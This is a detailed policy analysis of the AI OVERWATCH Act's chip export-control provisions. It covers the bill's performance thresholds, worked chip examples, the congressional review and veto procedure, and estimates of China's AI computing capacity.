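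The later texts renamed the document the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and broadened it. In the U.S. Senate version it must contain a government-wide plan "to win the artificial intelligence race", an account of the consequences if China won, and recommended policy changes. The question about China's chip program remains, and the assessment now covers fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Commerce now writes it instead of the Director of National Intelligence, together with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the White House science office. Commerce only has to coordinate with the intelligence director, so the department that approves the sales would be assessing the argument for them. The sponsors also softened the requirement for a numerical estimate of what China could do with only its own chips, which Commerce must now provide "to the extent feasible".

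### The exemption for trusted US companies

One part of the bill would loosen export controls. US rules require licenses for advanced chips going to many countries besides China, which can delay American companies building data centers in friendly countries. The bill would lift some of those requirements for a "trusted United States person", a company that BIS has approved, as long as the company or its subsidiary keeps ownership and control of the chips once they are running. Khawam names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as examples of cloud providers that might qualify.

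A company would have to keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States. Entities based in countries of concern could together own no more than 10 percent of the company. The company would also need safeguards against theft, diversion and unauthorized remote use, and would have to pass an audit or formally attest to its compliance every year. BIS would have 90 days from enactment to consult the public and write the detailed standards.

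The exemption became tighter between December and April. The original bill allowed it for any destination except the six listed as countries of concern. S. 4456 also excludes every country that Commerce lists as under a US arms embargo, and it requires "robust know-your-customer standards", meaning the company must check who is using its chips.

The July version may have dropped the exemption. Banks's May summary devoted two of its four bullet points to the exemption, but his July summary does not mention it. That omission is stronger evidence of removal than his silence on the cancellation and the freeze, which he had never advertised. Dropping the exemption would remove one of the bill's main attractions for the large cloud companies.

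### Remote access

The bill would require a license to export, reexport or transfer a chip to a company in a country of concern, or to one whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. This would cover chips sent to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, but not a Chinese company that rents computing time from a Malaysian-owned data center, because nobody has sent that company a chip. This gap matters because of the reports about Megaspeed and about Chinese developers using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

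S. 4456 does almost nothing about remote access. The April text removed the words "physical and remote" from the description of what the strategy covers, leaving only "access". It mentions remote access just once, in the security standards for trusted companies. Those standards could keep Chinese customers off some American-owned machines, but a foreign data center company could not join the trusted program unless BIS later extended it to allied countries.

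In July the sponsors added a requirement that Commerce, before approving a license for a less advanced chip, certify that the export would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties". This resembles the January 2026 rule's condition on remote access by military users. The certification covers chips that BIS licenses for sale to countries of concern, so it still leaves out chips that a Malaysian company buys and rents to Chinese customers.

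Faisal reports that the December version targets Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centers abroad, in language that Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican on the Banking Committee, supported. If the final text does that, it will be stricter on this point than any earlier version. Its effect will depend on whether it requires BIS to license such rentals, which would change the market, or only tells Commerce to study them or permits it to write rules, which might change nothing for years.

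### Working out which version a news report describes

The date of an article helps, but it is not enough. PolicyRisk's page includes cosponsors who joined after the January committee vote, yet its summary describes the December text, with Venezuela among the countries of concern and no ban on restricted chips. The details are a better guide:

- A bill that only requires notice to Congress and a "national security strategy" is Mast's original. So is any version that names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.
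- A ban on Blackwell chips with no end date points to a text from between January and June 2026. If the article also says that Congress could pass a resolution to block an H200 sale, it is describing one of the House texts, because S. 4456 provides for notice and a waiting period but has no clause on such resolutions.
- A ban of 18 months means the July text or the December one. The number needs a second look, though, because the original House bill also contains an 18-month period, during which BIS could not change the definition of a covered chip.
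- Limits on Chinese companies renting chips in other countries point to the December version.

Some reports also attribute provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act that come from the two bills that accompanied it. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that endorsed all three bills, distinguishes between them. Location tracking is in the Chip Security Act, and limits on chipmaking equipment are in the MATCH Act.

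## Working out which chips would be banned and which reviewed

The AI OVERWATCH Act classifies chips by measurement rather than by product name, so anyone with a chip's specifications can work out how the bill would treat it. The limits below come from the Senate bill, S. 4456, and separate restricted chips from covered chips. The bill bans restricted chips from countries of concern, while BIS could still license covered chips after notifying Congress. A chip below all the limits falls outside the bill, although BIS's existing rules may still require a license.

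### The measurements

For its two main measures, the bill adopts the definitions in BIS's chip rule as they stood on January 1, 2026. The first measure, total processing performance, is the one that BIS's January rule also uses:

*total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed*

Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, so its score is the same. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

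Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200, a speed possible only when the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. BIS's definition excludes the gain from that shortcut. Someone who used the advertised figure would get a score above 31,000 and wrongly conclude that the bill bans the H200.

The second measure is performance density:

*performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters*

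The area includes every logic die in the package that uses modern three-dimensional transistors, as all leading chips do, but excludes the memory. A density limit stops suppliers from getting around the speed limit by selling small, advanced chips for buyers to link together.

The bill also uses two figures that need no calculation. One is memory bandwidth, which the bill calls DRAM bandwidth. The other is interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. This rate matters when thousands of chips work on one model.

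### The limits

A chip belongs to a class if it meets all the conditions in any one row for that class. Every restricted chip is also a covered chip, but the ban overrides the review.

| Class | Total processing performance | Performance density | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 4,800 or more | Any | None |
| Covered | 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more | None |
| Covered | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more | None |
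| Covered | Any | Any | Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or at least 1,700 for the two together |
| Restricted | 21,000 or more | Any | None |
| Restricted | 1,600 or more | 21 or more | None |
| Restricted | As in any of the first three rows | As in the same row | First marketed after January 1, 2026 |

The first three rows reproduce the limits that BIS adopted in October 2023. The bill also covers anything BIS classifies under its advanced-chip headings or that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those products. That wording would let BIS require review of a chip that narrowly missed every numerical limit. The ban has no similar catch-all, so it would not apply to a chip that narrowly missed the restricted limits.

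The bill excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores about 5,300 and would otherwise be covered. The exclusion depends on what the maker intends, so it would apply even if a Chinese buyer filled a data center with gaming cards. BIS's controls on such cards would remain.

S. 4456 also excludes central processing units, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. The December 2025 House bill did not exclude them, so it could have covered a server processor with unusually fast memory.

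Both classes include products that contain such a chip, so a server full of H200s needs the same review as the H200 itself. The bill does not add together the scores of the chips inside a product. The scores of eight H200s in one server would total more than 126,000, but the server would still count as covered and not restricted.

### Four chips worked through

The speeds and bandwidths below are the manufacturers' published figures or, for the H20, widely reported ones. The areas for the MI325X and the B200, a leading Blackwell chip, are estimates.

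| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Result under S. 4456 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Reviewed |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Reviewed |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | About 2,400 | About 8.7 | 6,000 | Reviewed |
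| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 1,600 | About 22.5 | 8,000 | Banned |

The MI325X falls less than half a percent below the bill's processing performance limit of 21,000, and the H200 falls about 7 percent below its density limit. Such small margins suggest that the limits were set to allow chips the administration had already agreed to sell. BIS used the same 21,000 figure in the January rule that opened the way for H200 sales. The bill would let those sales continue, subject to review, while banning most faster chips.

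The MI325X's result also depends on which dies count toward its area. AMD builds the chip from eight small computing dies stacked on four larger ones that handle connections. Counting only the computing dies, which total about 920 square millimeters, would give a density near 23, and the chip would be banned. BIS's definition counts both kinds because both use three-dimensional transistors.

The bill would ban the B200 on speed alone, so the density limit matters mainly for smaller versions. The B200 has two large dies. A chip with just one would score about 18,000, below the speed limit. Its density would still be about 22.5, so the bill would ban it even if Nvidia had marketed it before 2026.

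Blackwell is a design family that includes weaker products, though press reports often describe the restricted class as "Blackwell chips". One of the weaker products is Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 server card, announced in March 2025. It scores only about 8,000, so under these limits it would be reviewed rather than banned. Khawam writes more precisely that the ban covers Nvidia's "top-tier" Blackwell chips.

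### The lower limit for newly marketed chips

The last row of the limits table covers data center chips first marketed after January 1, 2026. The bill would ban these chips starting at the limits that only trigger a review for older ones. A new chip as fast as the H200 would therefore be banned, while the H200 itself could still go to China with a license.

Khawam traces this rule to the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall just below the export limits then in force. A chip with a processing performance of at least 2,400 is controlled if its density reaches 1.6, while a chip below 2,400 is controlled only if its density reaches 3.2. The H20 has a performance of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It is a cut-down H100, and the cores that Nvidia switched off still count toward its area, which lowers its density.

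With the 21,000 limit alone, Nvidia could again have designed a chip to fall just under the limit, this time with much higher performance, by cutting down a Blackwell chip to a score of 20,900, about a third faster than the H200. It could have kept the density below 21 by enlarging the die or disabling part of it. The rule for new chips removes most of the benefit of doing this. A new chip can avoid the ban with a score of up to 4,800 only if its density stays below 1.6. At a score of 4,800, that would take about 3,000 square millimeters of silicon, more than three and a half times the H200's area. The practical ceiling is probably just under 2,400, or 15 percent of the H200's score.

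Khawam concludes that "future chips cannot be designed around the rules." That is right about the review but too strong about the ban, because the ban's rule for new chips uses the speed and density limits but not the bandwidth limits. If Nvidia launched an exact copy of the H20 in 2027, its score of 2,368 and density of 2.9 would keep it out of the restricted class. Its memory bandwidth would make it a covered chip, which BIS could license after notifying Congress. Nvidia could give the new chip much faster memory than the H20's and still avoid the statutory ban. BIS's January rule presumes denial for chips with memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second or more, but BIS could change that rule without Congress.

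What counts as a new chip is also open to dispute, because S. 4456 does not define "first marketed" or specify whether an improved version of an old chip gets a new date. The H200 is essentially the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, and Nvidia sold it as a new product. If Nvidia upgraded the H200's memory in the same way, it could argue that the integrated circuit was the old one. BIS could reply that Nvidia had never offered customers this product before. Treating the upgrade as a new chip fits the rule's purpose better, but an administration that wanted the sale might prefer to treat it as the old one.

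### Whether the bill reaches the H20

News accounts disagree about whether the bill covers the H20. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that the draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. Khawam wrote that the January text's speed limits probably don't cover the H20, though its memory limits "may still capture it". The two accounts suggest that the House committee raised the threshold in January.

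The H20 is a covered chip under both the December bill and S. 4456. The two texts use the same limits, including 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 4,000. Khawam is right that the H20 falls below the speed limits, but its memory bandwidth alone is enough to make it a covered chip. The January text came between the two and also had memory limits, so it very likely covered the H20 too.

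Every published text of the bill would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips, so any H20 licenses still in use when the bill became law would end along with those for the H200. Coverage of the bill has focused on the stronger chips. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* names the H200 and the MI325X as chips whose sale Congress could block.

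Covering the H20 makes sense if the aim is to limit inference as well as training, because the chip has more than 80 percent of the H200's memory bandwidth. It has only 15 percent of the H200's processing performance, so it would look minor under a test based on speed alone.

### Which versions keep these limits

The House amendment Mast proposed in June 2026 has the same numbers as S. 4456 for both classes and the same rule for new chips. Khawam's account of the January committee text is consistent with these provisions but gives no figures. The December 2025 bill has only the limits for covered chips.

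The defense bill versions are harder to judge. The Office of Senator Jim Banks summarized the July text as a ban on the "most advanced" chips and certifications for "less advanced" ones, but did not give the cutoff between them. In December, Faisal reported a ban on Blackwell-class chips and a 30-day review for other advanced ones. Both descriptions fit the limits in S. 4456, but they would also fit a bill that had dropped the rule for new chips.

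BIS's January rule, which Banks said the July version codifies, has no cutoff date. If the negotiators copied its limits, Nvidia could design a new chip for China that was faster than the H200 and still seek a license for it. Readers can check whether the final text keeps the cutoff by looking for the date January 1, 2026, in its definition of a restricted chip. The figure of 21,000 doesn't show which version the negotiators followed, because both the BIS rule and S. 4456 use it.

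### Fixed limits in a fast-moving industry

Any fixed limit that Congress writes into law will become outdated as chips improve, and the limit of 4,800 already is. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, scores 4,992. Over time, a ban on every new data center chip above that level will cover products that American buyers consider ordinary or even slow. Huawei's Ascend 910C already scores more than 12,000 by outside estimates, so the bill would forbid American companies to sell China new chips much weaker than one it can make itself. The ban would cost those companies money, but the sales would not necessarily be harmless, since China's factories still cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

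The limits could also become too loose, because the H200 and the MI325X would remain eligible for licenses however much developers learned to do with them. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the controls. If they are meant to keep China behind the United States, an H200 matters less each year as American companies move to faster chips. But the same chip may matter more each year if the aim is to deny China's military a particular ability, such as finding software flaws automatically, because better software lets it do more.

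S. 4456 allows BIS to change the limits for either class and add new measures, but only after the 24-month wait that follows Commerce's AI strategy. BIS could, for example, close the gap for new chips with fast memory by adding a bandwidth limit to the ban. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, which includes Defense, Energy and State as well as Commerce, would have to approve each change, but Congress would have no vote. The bill does not say who decides whether a change would harm national security, and it does not require BIS to publish its reasoning.

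These conditions are stricter than those in the December 2025 bill, which would have let BIS change the limits after 18 months with the committee's vote alone. But all four departments answer to the president, so a determined administration could probably obtain the votes and the security finding. The waiting period is therefore likely to restrain it more than the procedure does. If Commerce submitted the strategy in January 2027, BIS could not change the limits until January 2029, the month Trump's term ends. Khawam also expects the waiting period to last for most of the term.

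BIS could still respond to the next H20 during the two-year freeze on the statutory numbers, because the bill sets only a minimum level of control. BIS would keep its power under the 2018 act to require licenses for chips weaker than those the bill covers, and nothing in S. 4456 obliges it to approve a license for a covered chip. It could probably extend the congressional review as well, by classifying more products under the advanced-chip headings that the bill already covers. Without this flexibility, the freeze would be a serious weakness, since it would last at least twice as long as the year BIS took to close the gap that Nvidia's A800 and H800 had used.

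The freeze would thus restrict an administration that wanted to loosen controls much more than one that wanted to strengthen them. That suits the sponsors' purpose, but if the bill's limits turned out to be too strict, American companies would have to wait out the two years or persuade Congress to amend the law.

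## Reviewing a license and trying to block it

Suppose Tencent wants to buy 50,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which BIS could license under the bill after notifying Congress. The order is hypothetical but not unusually large, since BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent by May 2026. Suppose also that the bill is law, the freeze on new licenses has ended and the administration favors the sale. The steps below follow S. 4456, the Senate bill, until the waiting period ends. The attempt to block the sale follows the House texts, because S. 4456 has no procedure for blocking a sale.

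### The application and the certifications

The exporter applies to BIS and must meet the conditions of the January rule, such as the laboratory test and the screening of remote users. BIS coordinates its decision with Defense, Energy and State. If BIS refuses the license, the process ends, because Congress gets notice only of sales that BIS intends to approve.

S. 4456 prohibits general licenses, which let exporters ship to many buyers without applying each time. It also sets no minimum size, so an order for a single server would need the same review as Tencent's 50,000 chips. *US Approves H200 Chip Sales to Chinese Firms as Senate Advances Bill* (Nair, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that BIS had cleared H200s for ZTE Kangxun and the server maker Maginfra, and competing AMD chips for a subsidiary of Kingsoft. Each of those sales would need its own notice, and the committees would have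 no extra time if several arrived together.

To approve the Tencent sale, BIS must first send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee the application and the license it proposes to issue. These must show the quantity, the buyer and every condition. BIS must also certify four things:

- **End users.** The sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that Tencent "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. The US government must have no information indicating that it has done so or will.
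- **US supply.** The license will not harm the US defense industrial base, including American buyers' access to the chips and to major components such as high-bandwidth memory.
- **Computing lead.** The license will not harm America's technology leadership or its advantage over China in total installed computing power.
- **National security.** The license will not harm US national security in general.

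BIS must attach the analysis behind each certification and assess how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. If the Director of National Intelligence has a different assessment, the committees receive that too, so BIS could not easily hide a disagreement with the intelligence agencies.

Taken literally, the end-user certification would rule out Tencent. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, a label it disputes, and BIS would have to certify that the government had no information suggesting that it was one. No license condition could fix this, because the certification covers Tencent's past as well as its future. Chinese law also requires companies to help the country's security services, and BIS would have to explain how the license addressed that.

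The computing certification is even stricter, because almost any sale reduces the American lead. If American data centers had 100 units of computing power and China's had 10, selling China one more unit would cut the ratio from 10 to about 9.1. BIS could argue that one unit is too little to count as harm, or that Tencent would otherwise have installed Chinese chips of equal power. An administration that wanted the sale would probably make one of those arguments, but an administration that opposed it could cite the certification requirement as a reason to refuse every application.

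The supply certification was harder to meet in Mast's original House bill. It required enough memory and other major components to fill "the entirety of the demand" from American buyers, which would have been nearly impossible to certify during a shortage. Supporters had emphasized supply. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) argues that American companies should not have to wait in line behind customers in countries of concern.

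The certifications need no approval from anyone outside the executive branch. S. 4456 gives the committees no power to reject one as false or incomplete, and it sets no penalty for an official who signs a weak one. Courts could do little to review them, because the 2018 act that the bill amends exempts export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. The certifications would restrain officials unwilling to sign something they thought untrue, and would give Congress a document to question officials about.

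The version in the Senate's July defense package appears to require less. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Commerce would certify that a sale does not undermine US supply or divert global chipmaking capacity, does not violate "existing end user or use controls", and does not give unauthorized parties remote access. Tencent could pass the end-user test, because BIS has already approved sales to it under the existing controls. But Tencent also runs a large cloud business, so for the remote access certification BIS would have to consider who rents the chips as well as who owns them.

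### The 30 days, and 60 in summer

BIS cannot issue the license until at least 30 days after the committees receive the certifications. S. 4456 requires 60 days for notices sent between July 10 and September 7, which allows for Congress's long summer recess. A notice sent on July 10 would hold up the license until September 8, but if the notice were sent on July 9, BIS could approve the license on August 8, when most members are away.

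Congress gets no extra time for other recesses. BIS could send the Tencent notice on December 15 and issue the license on January 14, and much of the wait would fall over the holidays. If a new Congress began in between, any resolution against the sale would lapse and have to be reintroduced. The bill does not specify whether the review period restarts if BIS changes the license after sending the notice.

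During the wait, committee members can ask for briefings, hold hearings and urge BIS to withdraw or change the license. S. 4456 provides no formal process beyond that, but the House texts bar the license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days.

### Passing a joint resolution

Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers in the same form before the president can sign or veto it. The Tencent resolution would therefore go to the president whose administration had proposed the sale.

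Mast's original bill used the fast-track procedure from the law on arms sales. If a Senate committee held a resolution to block a license for ten days, any senator could then move to bring it to the floor. Debate would be limited to ten hours, so opponents could not filibuster the resolution, and it would need only a simple majority to pass. In the House, the resolution would have priority on the floor only after the committee had approved it.

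The House amendment that Mast proposed in June 2026 keeps the resolution but drops the fast track. A committee could then decline to act on the resolution, the Senate majority leader could decline to schedule it, and ending debate in the Senate would normally take 60 votes. Dropping the fast track probably matters more than the difference between the June text and S. 4456. Congress can already pass a law against a chip sale at any time, so a blocking clause without a fast track gives it almost no new power.

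The June clause might still help with disclosure. Licensing information is normally confidential, but the amendment lets a resolution include the buyer's name and the quantity and technical specifications of the chips. The resolution could not include other licensing details, such as the price or the license conditions.

Congress also has less than 30 days to pass the resolution, because it must be enacted, not just passed, before day 30. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, and a president who wanted the sale would have good reason to use all ten. The calendar below assumes that the committees received the notice on Monday, April 12, 2027.

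| Date in 2027 | Days since notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, April 12 | 0 | The committees receive the certifications |
| Tuesday, April 13 | 1 | Members introduce a resolution |
| Wednesday, April 28 | 16 | Last day to send the president a resolution passed by both chambers and leave a full day for an override |
| Monday, May 10 | 28 | The president's ten days end with a veto |
| Tuesday, May 11 | 29 | Last day for both chambers to override |
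| Wednesday, May 12 | 30 | BIS may issue the license |

The president's ten days span 12 calendar days here because two Sundays do not count. Congress has 16 days to write, debate and pass the resolution in both chambers, then one day to hold two override votes. Under the original fast track, a senator who introduced the resolution on April 13 might have to wait until Friday, April 23, to force it out of committee. That would leave three working days for both chambers to pass it.

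If the resolution reached the president on April 30, the president could hold it until May 12 without signing or vetoing it, and BIS could issue the license that day. Congress could still override a later veto, and the resulting law could forbid shipments not yet made. An order of 50,000 chips might take months to deliver, so the law could still stop some of it.

In the June text, the summer extension lengthens the notice that BIS must give before approving a license, but Congress still has 30 days to enact a resolution. Khawam describes the January committee text as giving Congress the whole notice period, 60 days in summer, to pass one. If BIS gave notice on July 10, the June text would require Congress to enact the resolution before August 9, although BIS could not approve the license until September 8.

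### The votes needed to override a veto

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if every member votes. The president can therefore block an override and preserve the sale with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators, however the other chamber votes. Absences lower these numbers slightly. If 400 representatives and 94 senators voted, an override would take 267 and 63.

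If all 56 Democrats in the next Senate opposed the Tencent sale, they would need 11 Republicans to override a veto. Enough Republicans support the bill to make that conceivable, but it is easier for them to vote for a general rule than to overturn a particular decision by their own party's president. The House committee's 42 to 2 vote for the bill is therefore weak evidence that two thirds of the House would vote against a sale.

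### Whether the Senate version has a blocking vote

S. 4456, the Senate version, does not give Congress a vote to block sales, though press reports often say it does. Its section on notice to Congress contains the certifications and the waiting periods, but no joint resolution. When FDD Action endorsed the House bill in January, it explained that Congress could block a license by enacting a resolution. When it endorsed S. 4456 in April, it mentioned only certifications and 30 days' notice (FDD Action, 2026).

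The evidence on the July defense package points the same way but is less certain. Banks's summary lists certifications but no vote. Nair reported later that month that the package would give Congress 30 days to pass a blocking resolution, but Nair's article is a weak source on this point. Its byline is that of a "Forkast mind", apparently an AI writer, and its subheading wrongly calls Jeffrey Kessler the commerce secretary. It also moves from the defense package to the House committee's vote within two sentences, so it may have attributed the House procedure to the Senate text.

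It is less clear whether the December version includes a blocking vote. Faisal reports that it would give Congress "a 30-day window to block" licenses for chips below the Blackwell class. House and Senate negotiators wrote that version together, so the House side could have restored Mast's clause, but the phrase could also loosely describe a 30-day notice period. The words "joint resolution" in the final text would confirm a blocking vote, though the vote would add little unless the text also limits Senate debate or gives the resolution priority.

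### The record on arms sales

The House sponsors modeled the review on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before approving a major arms sale to most countries, and 15 days before approving one to NATO members and certain other allies. Congress can then pass a joint resolution of disapproval. According to Khawam, members have introduced about 300 of these resolutions, and none has blocked a sale.

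Congress came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, when it passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia and President Reagan vetoed it. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds needed. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them, and the Senate fell well short of overriding him.

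Those failures understate Congress's influence. In 1986 Reagan had already removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to win votes. Other presidents could drop or change a sale before any resolution existed, and the count of 300 would not include those cases.

Most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department first shares a proposed sale with the committees for a confidential review, which typically lasts 20 to 40 days depending on the weapon and the country. Staff ask for classified briefings and raise concerns about the buyer. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee can then place a hold, which is a request to delay the sale. An inspector general reported in 2020 that the State Department "generally will not formally notify" a sale under a hold, so one of these lawmakers can often delay a sale even when 60 senators voting against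 it could not stop it.

Holds depend on custom, which Khawam argues has lasted because both branches gain from it. Administrations avoid public fights that could embarrass a foreign government, while members of Congress can influence sales without forcing a vote on each one. Administrations also fear that ignoring Congress could lead to tighter laws. After Trump used an emergency exception in 2019 to bypass the review of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, members of both parties threatened to abolish the exception. In February 2025 his administration sent Congress formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee hold, which the lawmaker who placed it had no legal way to enforce.

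The AI OVERWATCH Act does not create an informal review either. Khawam thinks writing one into law would probably backfire, because the existing system works through confidentiality and consent, and a legally binding hold could be unconstitutional. But he doubts that an informal review would develop by custom for chips while the administration opposes the whole policy. Without one, the committees would have to decide on a complicated sale within 30 days, with no earlier warning.

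The administration may be even less likely to cooperate because Elizabeth Warren, a sponsor of the bill, is in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee in January. If the administration followed the custom for arms sales, she could hold up the Tencent license indefinitely. If it wanted to sell H200s, it would have little reason to give her that power unless it feared that Congress would otherwise pass a complete ban.

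The arms law lets a president skip the review by declaring an emergency. S. 4456 and the House texts are stronger on this point because they have no such exception. A president would have to wait the full 30 days before allowing H200 sales to Tencent.

### Why "veto power" is misleading

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, which announced the original bill, says Congress "may block the export through a joint resolution of disapproval." It doesn't mention that the president can veto that resolution. Tom's Hardware wrote, less precisely, that Congress wanted "veto power" over chip exports. If Congress does nothing, the Tencent sale goes ahead.

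Congress once had a power much closer to a veto over arms sales. The 1976 law let both chambers block a sale by simple majorities, without sending anything to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions this way. Congress changed the arms law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The change resolved the constitutional problem but made the procedure far harder to use.

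In August 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would have given Congress real power to stop sales. According to Congress.wiki, it would ban advanced AI chip shipments to China, with narrow exceptions such as humanitarian uses, unless Commerce approved a shipment after a security review and Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it. Either chamber could stop the Tencent sale by not passing the resolution, and 41 senators could normally stop it by refusing to end debate. The bill avoids the problem in *Chadha* because each approval would be a law.

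The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress information and time. Khawam argues that a president would have to use political capital to make a controversial sale, because notice brings the decision into public view. For chips, that publicity would depend on the committees, because the bill sends them the license in confidence and does not require anyone to publish it. The public might learn of the Tencent sale only if a committee chair released the details or a member introduced a resolution.

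### The constitutional dispute

Some opponents argue that the bill would intrude on the president's power over foreign affairs under Article II of the Constitution. David Sacks wrote "Correct" when he shared a social media post that described the bill as an assault on presidential authority.

The main reply is that presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated its Article I power over foreign commerce to them, through four comprehensive laws on dual-use goods since 1949 and a separate law on arms. Sacks is right that the bill would reduce the president's authority, but Congress can narrow that authority by passing another law. The review procedure also has a good precedent, since no court has struck down the joint resolution process for arms sales.

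The precedents for the flat ban on restricted chips are somewhat less close. Khawam cites a provision of the arms law that prohibits weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism, and a 1998 law that reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control over them from Commerce to State after concerns about China. Neither exactly matches a ban with no waiver, since the first allows the president to waive the ban when a sale is essential to national security, and the second changed who decided without banning sales. But they show that Congress can take export decisions away from a president who wants looser controls, and its power over foreign commerce doesn't obviously require it to include an exception.

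### Reviewing the strongest chips instead of banning them

Khawam thinks there is a strong case for putting Blackwell and other restricted chips through congressional review too, instead of banning their sale. A ban reflects the threat as lawmakers see it when they vote. If the technology or relations with China changed, the ban could stay in place simply because Congress had not repealed it. He thinks the arms law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets out a process and leaves the outcome of each sale open.

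Review would also let an administration quietly withdraw a proposed sale after hearing objections. Khawam argues that a ban signals distrust and invites resistance if BIS cannot revise its terms until around the end of Trump's presidency. His alternative would include informal holds. It would have no emergency exception, because he sees no plausible reason to rush advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

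Review would still leave the final decision with the president unless two thirds of both chambers objected. If the Tencent order were for Blackwell chips, the same 34 senators could protect it. Khawam acknowledges that his proposal needs an administration that accepts congressional oversight as legitimate, and that the bill's drafters probably concluded they could not count on one. His doubts about informal holds for H200s apply even more to Blackwell chips, because a mistaken approval would do more damage.

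His objection to permanence applies much more to the open-ended ban in S. 4456 than to the 18-month ban in the July defense package. Krishnamoorthi's procedure, if applied only to restricted chips, would also avoid a rigid ban. A president could seek permission for a particular Blackwell sale if circumstances changed, but the sale could not go ahead until Congress voted for it.

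## Judging whether the bill would limit China's computing power

The AI OVERWATCH Act mainly controls sales that need a license, so its effect depends on how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise buy under license. Supporters cite estimates in the high hundreds of thousands. Actual licensed sales have been far smaller. Chinese companies also get American computing power through smugglers, foreign subsidiaries and machines rented abroad.

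### Where the supporters' figures come from

The most quoted estimate is that the January rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what its own factories would make in 2026. An H200-equivalent is the processing performance of one H200, whatever chips supply it. Egan and Sanders explain the calculation in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). They used data from the research group Epoch AI to infer that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s by the end of 2025. They assumed that 85 percent went to American users, roughly the US share of AI computing power outside China. Half of those 1.7 million chips is 850,000, and AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000.

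The estimate of Chinese output averages two forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 and another 100,000 of a newer model. In processing performance, these equal roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200s, which average 390,000. The cap is therefore 3.9 times Chinese output under SemiAnalysis's forecast and 1.6 times under Bloomberg's.

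Huawei has since moved to the Ascend 950PR, a newer but weaker chip than the 910C. It aims to make about 750,000 of them in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At Huawei's published speeds, that many would equal about 380,000 H200s, very close to the CNAS average.

The cap itself could also rise. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* projects that it will grow by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, while Egan and Sanders think American purchases of the H200 have mostly leveled off. They calculate that the cap would reach 2.3 million chips if BIS licensed every type of chip the rule allows.

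Supporters also say that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports the bill, used that range in June in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). The source he cites, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), compared the two companies' published product plans and found a fivefold gap, which it projected would grow to seventeenfold by late 2027. The figure of eight probably reflects Huawei's weaker 950PR chip.

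These comparisons use each chip's highest total processing performance. Nvidia's B300, a leading Blackwell chip, scores about 60,000 on 4-bit numbers but about 36,000 on 8-bit numbers, which is roughly three times the 910C's score. The gap is therefore smaller for work that needs more precise numbers. Published speeds, however, make Huawei's chips look closer to Nvidia's than they are in practice. By those speeds, the 910C has more than 75 percent of the Nvidia H100's processing performance, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well.

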